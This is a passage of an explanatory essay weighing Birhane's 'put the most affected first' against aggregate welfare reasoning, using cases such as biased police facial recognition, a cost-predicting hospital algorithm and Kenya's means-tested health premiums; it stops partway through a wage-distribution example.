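# Putting the Worst-Off Before the Majority in the Ethics of Technology

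## What it means to put the most affected first

In the ethics of technology, putting the most affected first means judging a system mainly by what it does to the people it harms most. The main rival position is to choose whatever does the most good in total, counting everyone equally. The two positions often lead to the same judgment, since a system that helps many people and hurts nobody does well under both. They conflict when a system brings modest gains to many people and heavy losses to a few.

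In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), Abeba Birhane argues that any search for a solution should start from the individuals and groups a system affects most. She says designers should focus on the needs and welfare of those people, "not solutions that benefit the majority". She had in mind mainly software that makes predictions about people, such as who will commit a crime, do well in a job or repay a loan.

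### How a predictive system sorts people

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. A developer collects records of past borrowers, with some facts about each (income, debts, employment) and what happened afterwards. A training program searches the records for patterns that link the facts to the outcome. The finished system then gives each new applicant a score, which roughly estimates how much they resemble past defaulters. The bank picks a threshold and refuses everyone who scores above it. People choose the records, the outcome to predict and the threshold, and each choice changes who is refused.

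In this field, a "positive" is a flag, and it need not be good news. In lending, a false positive occurs when the system flags someone as a future defaulter who would have repaid, and a false negative occurs when it passes someone who then defaults. The first denies a reliable applicant her loan, while the second loses the bank money. In cancer screening, the patient bears both kinds of error, and a missed tumour is usually worse. Raising the threshold for a flag generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The group error rate is the share of people in a group about whom the prediction is wrong, in either direction.

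A low overall error rate can conceal a high error rate for a small group, because the overall rate is an average weighted by group size. Suppose a system is wrong about 50 of 1,000 people, or 5%. If 100 of the 1,000 belong to a minority and the system is wrong about 30 of them, its error rate is 30% for the minority and 2.2% for everyone else. A member of the minority is then more than thirteen times as likely to get a wrong prediction. If the minority had only ten members, the system could be wrong about all of them and add just one percentage point to the overall rate.

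The same weighting affects which system a developer prefers. Imagine a second design that does better for the minority and worse for everyone else:

| | Errors among the 100 | Errors among the 900 | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 30 (30%) | 20 (2.2%) | 50 (5%) |
| Second design | 10 (10%) | 50 (5.6%) | 60 (6%) |

If every error does the same harm, a developer who wants the fewest errors keeps the first design. A developer who puts the most affected first will probably switch, accepting 30 more errors in the majority in exchange for 20 fewer in the minority.

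Such gaps occur in practice. British police use face-matching software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs, and they run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. At a match threshold of 0.8, 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the database returned a match anyway, which is a false positive. The false positive rate was 0.0% for white men, 0.1% for white women, 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The rate for Black people as a whole, 5.5%, greatly understates the problem for Black women. The sample included only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% is imprecise (the standard error is 2.6 points), but the gap between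 Black women and Black men is far too large to put down to chance.

A false match harms the person in the database whose photograph comes up and who may then face police questioning, rather than the person in the suspect's picture. Most people a search returns belong to the same demographic category as the person in the picture, so the rate for Black women is a fair rough guide to the risk to other Black women.

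### The case for counting everyone equally

The two positions also conflicted in practice over the police software. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from National Police Chiefs' Council documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the Council reversed its order the following month.

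Some of those lost leads were presumably wrong, so the fall overstates what the police gave up. But in the National Physical Laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false positive and also cut the share of searches that found a person who was in the database from 99.0% to 91.9%. The photographs in that test were mostly good, so the loss could well be larger with the blurred images that investigators often have.

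Someone who counts everyone equally will want to know how much good the lost matches would have done. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, gives figures for a different system, the live cameras that London's Metropolitan Police use to scan passers-by. In 2024–25 these produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, and led to 962 arrests. Some of those arrests protected people who would otherwise have become victims, and those people are as real as the person wrongly stopped, even though nobody can name them.

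This is a serious moral view, and it appeals because it is impartial. Nobody's interests count for more because of the group they belong to or the attention their case attracts. Small groups' losses count in full, so a wrongful arrest enters the sum as a large loss. The sum could even come out against the police, because false matches also waste officers' time, as Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey. But the view rejects giving the most affected any extra weight beyond the size of their losses.

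### Birhane's two premises

The first of Birhane's two premises is that the harm from algorithmic systems falls mostly on people at the margins of society. She writes that the details vary with the data, design and setting, but this pattern stays constant. Her evidence includes pedestrian detection systems that made more errors on people with dark skin, and gender classification software whose built-in assumptions harm trans people. She also cites studies of search engines, criminal risk scores and medicine.

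All of that dates from before 2021, but later findings on face recognition are similar. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that gaps between groups persist in the US government's tests. In Britain, police inspectors concluded in November 2026 that the software for searching custody photographs is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also met investigators who did not know that a match is only a lead that needs corroboration, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

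The evidence better supports the claim that technology often works worst for marginal groups than the claim that it always does. Researchers tend to look for gaps by race and gender because they expect them there, and a series of cases cannot rule out exceptions. The National Physical Laboratory also found a large gap by age, although young adults as such are not an obviously marginal group. The false positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

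Errors are also only part of the harm. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a hypothetical bank whose algorithm grants fewer loans to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Because members of the minority face discrimination in school, housing and work, they are less likely to repay. Even if the algorithm is equally accurate for both groups, its refusals add to racial inequality in wealth. Cases like this are why Birhane wants designers to ask what a tool is for, who benefits and who loses before they ask whether its errors are evenly spread.

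Her second premise is epistemic privilege, the claim that oppressed people have an advantage in recognising the injustice they suffer. Most designers, she argues, come from privileged groups and are bad at seeing harm because they have not had to live with it. An account of harm should therefore begin with the testimony of those who bear it. Philosophers have raised several objections to this premise, and Birhane herself concedes that some harms may be invisible to designers and communities alike. For example, a woman whose photograph comes up as a false match in one of the police searches, and whom an officer then rules out, will probably never hear about it, so it took an experiment to find the pattern.

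### Where the ideas come from

Both premises rest on a contrast Birhane draws between two views of knowledge. In the "rational" view, which she traces to Descartes and Newton, a detached observer works out general truths. In the "relational" view, people come to know things, and become who they are, through their dealings with one another. She draws on several traditions for the relational view, relying most on three.

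One source is Black feminist thought, above all the work of the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins. In the journal *Signs*, Collins (1989) distinguishes between knowledge, which comes from books, and wisdom, which comes from living through something. The Black women she quotes trust a person who has been through an experience over one who has read about it, and they test new claims in conversation with others. But Collins does not conclude that being more oppressed than everyone else gives Black women the best standpoint. She writes that "this simply may not be the case", and she doubts that anyone can add up layers of oppression in that way. Birhane goes further than this source when she writes that the most marginalised hold the epistemic privilege.

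Ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa, holds that a person becomes a person through other people. Birhane cites Sabelo Mhlambi, and the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) summarises his argument that the harms of automated decision-making are fundamentally violations of this relational personhood. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, objects that the principles of ubuntu are too unclear to guide AI. Of five national AI strategies from African governments, he found that only Benin's drew on ubuntu, and then indirectly. Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, defend Birhane but acknowledge critics who point out that people have used ubuntu to justify patriarchal and nationalist practices. A narrower difficulty is that an ethic of mutual concern and communal harmony gives everyone a reason to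 care about a member who suffers, but not obviously a reason to put that member's gains before everyone else's.

The last is enactive cognitive science, which holds that minds arise from living bodies engaging with their surroundings and with each other. De Jaegher (2019), in *Loving and knowing*, gives the example of dementia. Psychologists test patients' emotional skills by asking them to sort photographs of faces into happy, sad, angry and so on. Patients get worse at this, so psychologists conclude that they lose their emotional capacities. Yet people close to a patient find that emotional connection, which the test misses, is among the last things to go. This argument is about how to know people and doesn't rank their interests. Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2021), in *Enactive Ethics*, write that enaction "is not a theory of ethics", though they think it can contribute to the foundations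 of one.

All three traditions offer a good deal of guidance on how to learn about harm, but much less on how to trade one person's benefit against another's.

### Three claims in one slogan

"Put the most affected first" conflates three claims that need separate support. The agenda claim is that the problems of the most affected should decide what designers work on. The knowledge claim is that their testimony should carry special authority on what the harm is. The weight claim is that benefits to them count for more than equal benefits to others.

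The slogan's history shows some separation between the two arguments for it. In *Algorithmic Injustices*, a short earlier paper, Birhane and Cummins (2019) also call for starting with the most affected, and they contrast this with majority benefit in almost the same words. They argue only from the premise that people at the margins suffer most. The argument from epistemic privilege first appears in 2021.

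A person can also accept any one of these claims without the others. An official who accepts only the agenda claim, for example, could decide that false matches of Black women are the first thing to fix in police searches, have statisticians study the problem without interviewing anyone, and then adopt whichever remedy does the most good in total.

An economist who wants the greatest total benefit may still need testimony from the people affected, because she cannot weigh a harm that she does not understand. Facial recognition cameras in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, and he described being held for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. The economist can treat him as the authority on what that was like and still give his loss the same weight as an equal loss to anyone else.

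Giving extra weight to the interests of the worst-off does not require hearing from them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing the principles of a society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in it one will occupy. Bayrau and Chinganga note in *Introduction to GRACE's Discussion of Abeba Birhane's "Algorithmic Injustice"* that engineering students at Stanford often meet Rawls in this way, and they contrast his individual chooser with Birhane's communities. One person can carry out the exercise alone. Rawls thought it would lead to special concern for the least advantaged. The simplest way of expressing that concern is maximin, the rule that picks the option in which the worst-off do best. An engineer can apply maximin to a problem that somebody else chose.

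So an objection to one claim may not affect the others. For example, evidence that oppressed people sometimes misjudge the causes of their situation weakens the knowledge claim but doesn't affect the claim about weights.

The weight claim is also Birhane's least developed. Her phrase "starting point" suggests that designers begin with the most affected and may later consider everyone else. "Not solutions that benefit the majority" suggests a much stronger claim, that gains to the majority cannot justify a system at all. She does not say how much a gain to one group counts against a loss to the other. That is partly deliberate, since she offers her paper as critical examination and reflection, and distrusts attempts to turn ethics into a formula. But anyone choosing between the two designs in the table above needs some way to weigh the two groups.

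### Most affected and worst-off

The slogan is also ambiguous about whom it puts first. The most affected are the people harmed most by a particular technology, while the worst-off are those with the lowest overall well-being, whatever the cause. Birhane uses "impacted the most", "marginalized" and "most vulnerable" interchangeably, which matters little if her first premise holds, because the groups are then largely the same.

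The people most affected by a technology are not always the worst-off. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that known wrongful matches and arrests have mostly involved people who are not white. It also describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail after facial recognition linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She could not pay her bills and lost her home. Judging by group error rates, the technology usually serves people like her well, but she is among those it has harmed most, and that harm may have moved her towards the worst-off.

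Sometimes everyone in the most affected group is well off. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads X-rays and dismisses half its radiologists. The dismissed radiologists lose more than anyone else, but they remain among the better-paid people in the city. Patients in the city's poorest district, who used to wait weeks for a result, now get one the same day. An ethicist who literally puts the most affected first starts with the radiologists' jobs and may end up opposing the purchase. One who puts the worst-off first starts with the patients and probably supports it. An ethicist who takes the aggregate view would also support it if the gains to patients were large enough.

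## Testing how the problem has been framed

In the last example, the hospital's managers decided that the options were to buy the software or not. They also decided what the hospital was trying to achieve and whose gains and losses to consider. Problem framing means making choices like these before comparing solutions. A common objection to majority-benefit reasoning is that a total can be arithmetically correct and still rest on an unjust framing.

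A total depends on five such choices: the goal, the options, the baseline for counting gains and losses, the measure and the population. Goals are easy to overlook because they usually sound reasonable. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, discuss American universities that use predictions to recruit the best students for the least financial aid. A university can spend $20,000 a year on full tuition for one poor student, or split the money into $5,000 discounts for four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of the four then pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so the second plan brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. The calculation is correct and the predictions may be accurate, but the poor student gets no aid because the university's goal was revenue.

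### A total that leaves out the best option

Suppose a council pays housing benefit to 950 people and buys a tool that fills in the yearly application form from existing records. The tool saves 900 applicants one hour each. The other 50 have mistakes in their records, so the tool enters the wrong details, and they each spend 15 hours correcting the errors. Overall, applicants save 900 hours and lose 750, a net gain of 150 hours.

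The form is long because it asks for things the council doesn't need. Cutting those questions would save each of the 950 people half an hour, or 475 hours in total, and leave nobody worse off. The council never considered this because it was looking for software. If the council could tell in advance whose records were wrong, it might do better still by leaving those 50 people on the old form and gaining the full 900 hours.

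The baseline can hide a harm too. Suppose the council closed its advice desk a year earlier, which added two hours to every application. The tool saves 150 hours compared with today's form, but the closure and the tool together add 1,750 hours compared with the service before the closure. Both figures are correct, but someone who sees only the first will not ask whether to reopen the desk.

If the council measures time by the website's log of how long people spend on the form, it will record the 900 hours saved but miss most of the 750 hours lost, because the 50 people spend most of that time on the phone and in queues.

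The choice of population can be worse, because it can make a harm look like a benefit. Suppose the council surveys only people who complete an application, and 20 of the 50 give up. The recorded loss falls from 750 hours to 450, so the recorded gain rises from 150 to 450. The tool looks three times as good because 20 people gave up and lost their housing benefit. A framing can also leave out people who never use the system. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes route-planning software that improves the overall flow of traffic but diverts foot traffic away from the shops in some neighbourhoods.

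Guidance for developers covers part of this. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides problem formulation into three main decisions: what to predict, which facts to predict it from, and the "prediction universe", roughly the cases the predictions cover. Those decisions overlap with the choice of measure and population. A team could make all three carefully and still never ask whether the council needed a prediction.

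The example raises a real objection to the council's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the 50 deserve extra weight. Simplifying the form comes out 325 hours ahead of the tool when every hour counts the same. The council therefore failed by the aggregate standard, and we can criticize its decision without appealing to prioritarianism.

Testing the weight claim requires removing the better options. Suppose national law fixes the questions on the form and nobody can predict whose records are wrong. The choice is then between the tool and nothing, with every cost counted. Someone who counts everyone equally supports the tool. Someone who gives an hour lost by one of the 50 more than 1.2 times the weight of anyone else's hour opposes it, because 750 hours at that weight outweigh 900.

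### When cost stands in for need

One reply is that the people who choose the framing seldom bear the costs to minorities, so they tend to miss those costs more often than they exaggerate them. If the mistakes were random, ordinary care would be enough. On this view, a majority cannot be trusted to account for the costs honestly unless it pays special attention to whoever the framing leaves out.

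The best-known evidence comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that chooses patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The product's makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs. Need is hard to measure, but insurers already record medical costs, so the makers trained the system to predict each patient's costs over the following year.

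The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The system predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Those with the same score went on to cost roughly the same (at the median score, $5,147 and $4,995), but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Although the system did not use race as an input, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A system that predicted costs accurately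 was therefore bound to underestimate Black patients' needs.

How much difference would a correction make? The researchers first ran a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That is a measure of the bias more than a forecast of what a better system would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that nobody would have known about in advance. The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome to predict:

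| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

As the third column shows, a hospital that switched from predicting cost to predicting illness would reach about 40% more chronic illness with the same number of places. If the goal is to help sick people, the switch is better in total as well as better for Black patients, so this case resembles the council's form. Some healthier White patients would lose their places, but justifying that wouldn't require giving Black patients' illnesses extra weight. A count of chronic conditions is still a stand-in, since it doesn't measure whom the programme would help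 most, but it is much closer to the programme's purpose than cost is.

### What has happened since

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it and the researchers tried an outcome that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applied a different statistical test to the choice of outcome. The Black and White patients a model picked out as high-risk differed significantly when it used predicted cost, but the difference disappeared when it used chronic conditions instead.

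Changing the outcome isn't always enough, because the inputs can have the same fault. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a prediction of disease risk that depends partly on family history, which medical records capture less completely for Black participants. Ignoring race, which sounds impartial, led the algorithm to underestimate their risk. Taking race into account raised the Black share of the high-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

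*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues that research ethics committees concentrate on privacy, consent, bias and fairness, and seldom ask directly whether a study is predicting the right thing. A model can be accurate and pass formal fairness tests while sorting every group by the wrong target. The paper proposes a short list of prompts for reviewers and would reserve full review for studies that make claims about matters such as subgroups, equity or clinical use. It is a viewpoint article that cites some published cases but does not count how often reviewers miss the problem.

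Similar worries have arisen in southern Africa, where health services now use AI to decide who needs attention. In South Africa, a programme with 33 mobile clinics has used AI to help read chest X-rays for tuberculosis and has screened more than 450,000 people. Rennie Naidoo argues in Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) that a seemingly objective score of health need may partly reflect who can reach a clinic and which clinics keep digital records. People in poor rural areas appear less often in the data. Naidoo is summarising a conceptual paper and does not measure harm to any patient. The X-ray clinics also partly ease the worry, because a van that drives to a village adds to the people the health service knows about.

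### How a team settles on a problem

None of this requires hostility to minorities. Passi and Barocas show how it happens in an ordinary company. One of them worked for six months in 2017 on the data science team of a large American firm. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details to car dealers. The company wanted to send dealers better "leads" so that they would keep paying.

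The team first defined a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would be willing to finance, so the task was to match people to dealers. But few dealers shared their financing decisions, which left too little data. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges. The common view in the market was that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing. The team therefore treated a score above 500 as the mark of a good lead and set out to predict which people had one.

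Each step was sensible, but together they changed who would benefit. Under the matching version, most people had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the credit-score version, the company might never refer anyone with a score below 500, even though some dealers had lent to such people before. Passi and Barocas don't think the matching version is obviously fairer, since it would reproduce any prejudices the dealers already had, and the credit-score version might push dealers towards people they had previously ignored. They were struck that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice. The available data, the cost of buying more and the need for a working model determined it.

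The model did little better than chance on people close to the cutoff, and the company stopped the project, so nobody lost a loan because of it. This was one project in one firm, though Passi and Barocas saw similar patterns in the firm's other projects. The case is still good evidence of how omissions arise. The borrowers had the most at stake, but the problem's framing included them only as a product for dealers.

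### Kenya's health premiums

A case from 2026 illustrates all five choices in a system that covers most of a country. In October 2024 Kenya launched a new public health insurer, the Social Health Authority. About 83% of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy and have no payslips. They could choose to join the old insurer for a flat 500 shillings a month. Now they must pay 2.75% of their income, which a model estimates from 43 facts about the household, such as its roofing material and whether it owns a radio.

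Journalists got the list of facts and the formula through an information request, obtained the survey of 17,000 households the model was trained on, and rebuilt the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the rebuilt model overestimated the financial means of 80% of the poorest households and underestimated those of more than 60% of the richest. This is a known effect of regression, the statistical method behind the model, because its predictions cluster closer to the average than the real values do. Its errors also average zero across the households it is trained on, even when the errors for the poorest are large.

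The Authority did not release the model's weight for each fact, and it may have made adjustments that the journalists could not copy. But the rebuilt model explained about as much of the variation between households as a similar model in an academic paper co-written by at least one researcher who worked on the official system early on.

Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) reconstructs how the design came about. David Khaoya, an early developer, said the designers could try to assess either poor households or rich ones correctly, and the government chose the rich. He reasoned that a rich person who pays too little "will never own up", whereas a poor person who pays too much can appeal. This is an understandable argument about which mistakes get corrected, but it puts the work of correcting them on the people with the least time and money, as the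 council's tool did with the 50.

The goal also shifted. The president had promised care for everyone, with lower charges for lower earners, but an engineer recalled that the government later asked whether the model could have "a higher yield". On the population, the consultancy IDinsight warned just before the launch that the survey included too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas.

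The government's public measure is the number of people registered. Africa Check's *Kenya* (2026) reports that in his November 2026 address, President Ruto compared the 33.7 million people registered with the Authority with about 8 million under the old insurer in 2022, and presented the growth as evidence that families were better protected. Three months earlier, Kahenda's *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums* had reported how few of those registered were contributing. Each premium covers a household, so 5 million payers protect more than 5 million people. But people who do not pay risk being turned away from hospital, and counting registrations treats them as successes.

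How bad the system looks depends most on the baseline. Africa Uncensored describes a hypothetical farming couple who earn 11,000 shillings a month but whose income the model estimates at 18,500. At 2.75%, they should pay about 300 shillings but would pay about 510. That is nearly 70% more than they should pay under the law, but almost the same as the old flat fee of 500, except that payment is now compulsory.

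People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored expose over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026) reports that the Authority defended its method in a statement on 6 May 2026. Radio Generation's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* adds that the Authority calls the method global best practice, says its data are nationally representative, and maintains that the model largely favours low-income households. The last claim could be true when the model is compared with the old fee but false when it is compared with what the law promises. A nationally representative survey can also include too few very poor households for a model to learn much about them.

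### Does a lopsided framing justify extra weight?

These cases support the claim that omissions tend to run in one direction, and so does the choice of problems. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, cite a finding that American research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects White people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. Ulnicane (2024) argues that political debate about AI centres on its expected benefits, and that reports on gender and racial inequality risk being seen as something only women and minorities need to read. Like the evidence on error rates, these examples are not a random sample, but one of the causes is general: data are thinner about people whom institutions serve badly.

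However, the word "majority" is misleading here. Lin and Chen also mention an older estimate that less than a tenth of the world's health research money goes to diseases that afflict more than nine-tenths of its people. In Kenya, the model's mistakes favour the richest households. In both cases, the powerful have chosen a framing that leaves out a very large number of people, and an aggregate view that counted everyone correctly would help those people.

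If an official knows that her figures usually miss harms to one group, she has good reason to look for those harms first. If she can't measure them, she should probably raise her estimate. In practice this looks like the extra weight a prioritarian would give the group, but the prioritarian would give it even if the measurements were perfect. The official is guessing at harm missing from the total, so her adjustment should shrink as the measurements improve. If a hospital has already switched from predicting cost to predicting illness, for example, adding the old adjustment would count the same harm twice.

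### Structural injustice

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave a reason to distrust narrow framings even when the accounting is honest. She used the term "structural injustice" for social processes that put large groups "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" while widening the opportunities of others. Lin and Chen retell her example of Sandy, a fictional mother who becomes homeless although no landlord cheats her and no law discriminates against her. Rents, deposits, bus routes and the location of jobs each look acceptable alone, but together they leave her with nowhere to live.

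Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applies this to algorithms through another invented case. A technology company moves into a city and drives up rents. Mandy, a low-paid mother of two, faces eviction. After protests, the company funds cheap loans and allocates them with an algorithm that meets a recognised standard of fairness. Mandy gets the largest loan available, but she still can't afford to live in the city and ends up with debts she probably can't repay. Kasirzadeh argues that the fairness test covered the division of loans and ignored the rents. In terms of the five choices, the options included only loans, and the baseline was the city after the company had changed it.

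Much of this is again an argument for counting losses more carefully, since an aggregate view would include evictions and debts. Young's idea adds the objection that some people are at the mercy of others, which could hold even if the gains to everyone else outweighed the losses. Some defenders of the aggregate view would reply that living at others' mercy itself harms well-being and so belongs in the total.

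The wider the framing, the less practical guidance it gives a designer. A bank's programmer cannot lower the rents, and refusing Mandy a loan might bring the eviction forward. Lin and Chen answer with Young's view that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares responsibility for working with others to change it, and they list what people in various positions can do. That seems right about who should act, but it gives less help in choosing between two loan systems.

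### Refusing to build

Many lists of options leave out not building the system, or abandoning it after a trial, because the people who write them have a job to build something. Amsterdam abandoned a model for checking welfare applications after a trial. In *More than the Sum of its Parts*, Lopez (2024) argues that a system's systematic failures become unacceptable when the people it fails are both marginalised and dependent on the state for something important, since they can't go elsewhere. Her argument suggests that the case for refusing to build or keep a system is strongest under these conditions.

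Kenya's premiums fit that description. The government had been warned, and the case for at least a delay was strong. A former UN employee told Africa Uncensored that the organisation had advised against deploying the system in its current form. IDinsight found the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and suggested changes, but said it could not guarantee that they would improve it overall. When Lighthouse Reports tested those changes, the share of low-income households in the right band fell from 54% to 47%.

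But refusing to use the model leaves some other process in place, and that process may treat the worst-off worse. Kenya used to charge a street hawker and a prosperous shopkeeper the same 500 shillings a month. At 2.75% of income, a household earning less than about 18,200 shillings a month would owe less than that if its income were assessed accurately, and a household whose income the model overestimates may still pay less than it used to. Communities could instead pick out their own poorest members, but Lighthouse Reports notes studies in which models of this kind did better. Even so, a report for the Australian aid agency found that such models missed between 44% and 71% of poor households in the four countries it covered.

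The American hospital study also gives reason for caution about relying on human judgement. Doctors there could overrule the algorithm, and 19.2% of the patients who actually enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness at each score. The doctors therefore corrected very little of the bias. They were working from the algorithm's scores, so this doesn't show how they would have chosen without it, but it gives little support for simply handing the decision back to them.

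Refusal should therefore be assessed like any other option, including what the existing process does to each group. It should also specify what to refuse. The UN's reported advice concerned the system as it stood, which left room for a later version with a new survey that included more of the poorest households. A delay would also have harmed people, mainly families who could not afford the flat fee and would have stayed uninsured in the meantime. That harm has to be weighed against the harm to families like those whom Grace, a community health worker in Nairobi, helps to register. Most of them, she says, are billed 650 shillings a month. This is more than the old fee, and for families below the poverty line it can take a tenth of their income or more.

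## Deciding who is worst off

An official who wanted to put Kenya's worst-off first would have to decide whether they were the families who could never afford the old flat fee or the families the new formula overcharges. Better data would help, but she would also have to make four choices. She could rank people by how well off they are or by how much the system harms them. She could look at one moment or a whole life. She could measure what people have or how far they lag behind others. And she could rank individuals or groups.

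### Four ways to rank people

Imagine an energy company with a small fund to help its customers. In January its billing software wrongly cut off the heating of Martin, a dentist, for three weeks and overcharged Rosa, a cleaner, by £20. Martin is the most affected customer, but Rosa is still much worse off. Which of them comes first probably depends on what the money is for. If the company is making amends for its mistakes, the size of the harm matters most and Martin has the bigger claim, but Rosa has the bigger claim if it is giving away a surplus. Either way, the company should measure harm in well-being rather than pounds, since a £200 overcharge would hurt Rosa far more than Martin.

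Rosa earns £17,000 a year, while Emma, a medical student, lives on £11,000. But Rosa is 58 and has been poor since childhood, and Emma will probably earn several times Rosa's wage for most of her career. A company that looks at current income would help Emma first, while one that looks at whole lives would help Rosa. The whole-life ranking seems closer to what people mean by a hard life, but it relies on a forecast of Emma's earnings. Current income matters more for urgent needs such as heating, because Emma can't pay this winter's bill with a salary she will earn in ten years.

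Measures of algorithmic fairness usually cover only the short term. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, objects that an algorithm may satisfy such a measure only at a particular moment and only among a privileged part of the population, because people need money, education and confidence before they can apply for a loan or a job. He would judge a hiring algorithm by its effect on people's overall life prospects, including everything that having a job makes possible.

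The company gets the same order whether it ranks its customers by what they have or by how far they are below the average. The choice between absolute and relative position matters when the company compares places or policies. Suppose a new tariff would raise the poorest households' weekly income after bills from £40 to £45, and a typical household's from £100 to £150. The poorest would gain in absolute terms, but their income after bills would fall from 40% of the typical household's to 30%.

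*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt against looking only at relative position. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, and there are 40 units. If they share equally, nobody is worse off than anybody else, but all ten die, whereas an unequal division could save eight. Relative position still matters when people compete for the same thing. In Kasirzadeh's invented city, Mandy faces eviction because the technology company drove up rents, which could happen even if her wage never fell.

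The company could also rank districts instead of customers. Rosa rents a room in the richest district, so if the company starts with the poorest district, it will help some comfortable households there before it helps her.

### Individuals and group averages

Hertweck and colleagues argue that research on fair algorithms often blurs the choice between comparing individuals and comparing groups. Theories of justice mostly rank individuals, and maximin, for example, is usually about the single worst-off person. Rawls is a partial exception, because he illustrated his principle with the average expectations of social classes. Fairness measures compare groups, for example by checking whether the error rate is the same for women and men.

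A theory about individuals can give the opposite verdict when it is applied to groups instead. Take a floor rule, which gets everyone above a set minimum before maximising the total, and suppose that people need 100 units of income to survive. In group 1, 95% of people have 101 and the rest have 20, so the average is about 97. In group 2, 95% have 99 and the rest have 200, so the average is about 104. A developer who compares the averages with the floor will conclude that only group 1 needs help, although almost everyone in group 2 has too little to survive. Maximin has a similar problem, because a developer who raises the lowest group average can overlook the worst-off people if they belong to a group with many rich members.

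The paper's alternative starts from the fact that no real system achieves its ideal. A developer should first choose an ideal distribution among individuals and measure how far the system falls short of it, then check whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. On this account, fairness measures describe how deviations from the ideal are distributed, not the ideal itself.

Two of the paper's examples show why she needs to check both individuals and groups. In one, a class of students all deserve a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in a small minority. Because the minority is small, grades vary little overall and the class may pass the check on individuals, but comparing the groups exposes the bias. In the other, a bank clerk decides loans by tossing a coin. No group does worse than another, but the clerk ignores who deserves a loan.

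The hardest case for a ranking of individuals is a pair of wage distributions. Six people, three from group A and three from a marginalised group B, earn between €10 and €60 an hour:

| Hourly wage | €10 | €20 | €30 | €40 | €50 | €60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed distribution | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Split distribution | B | B | B | A | A | A |

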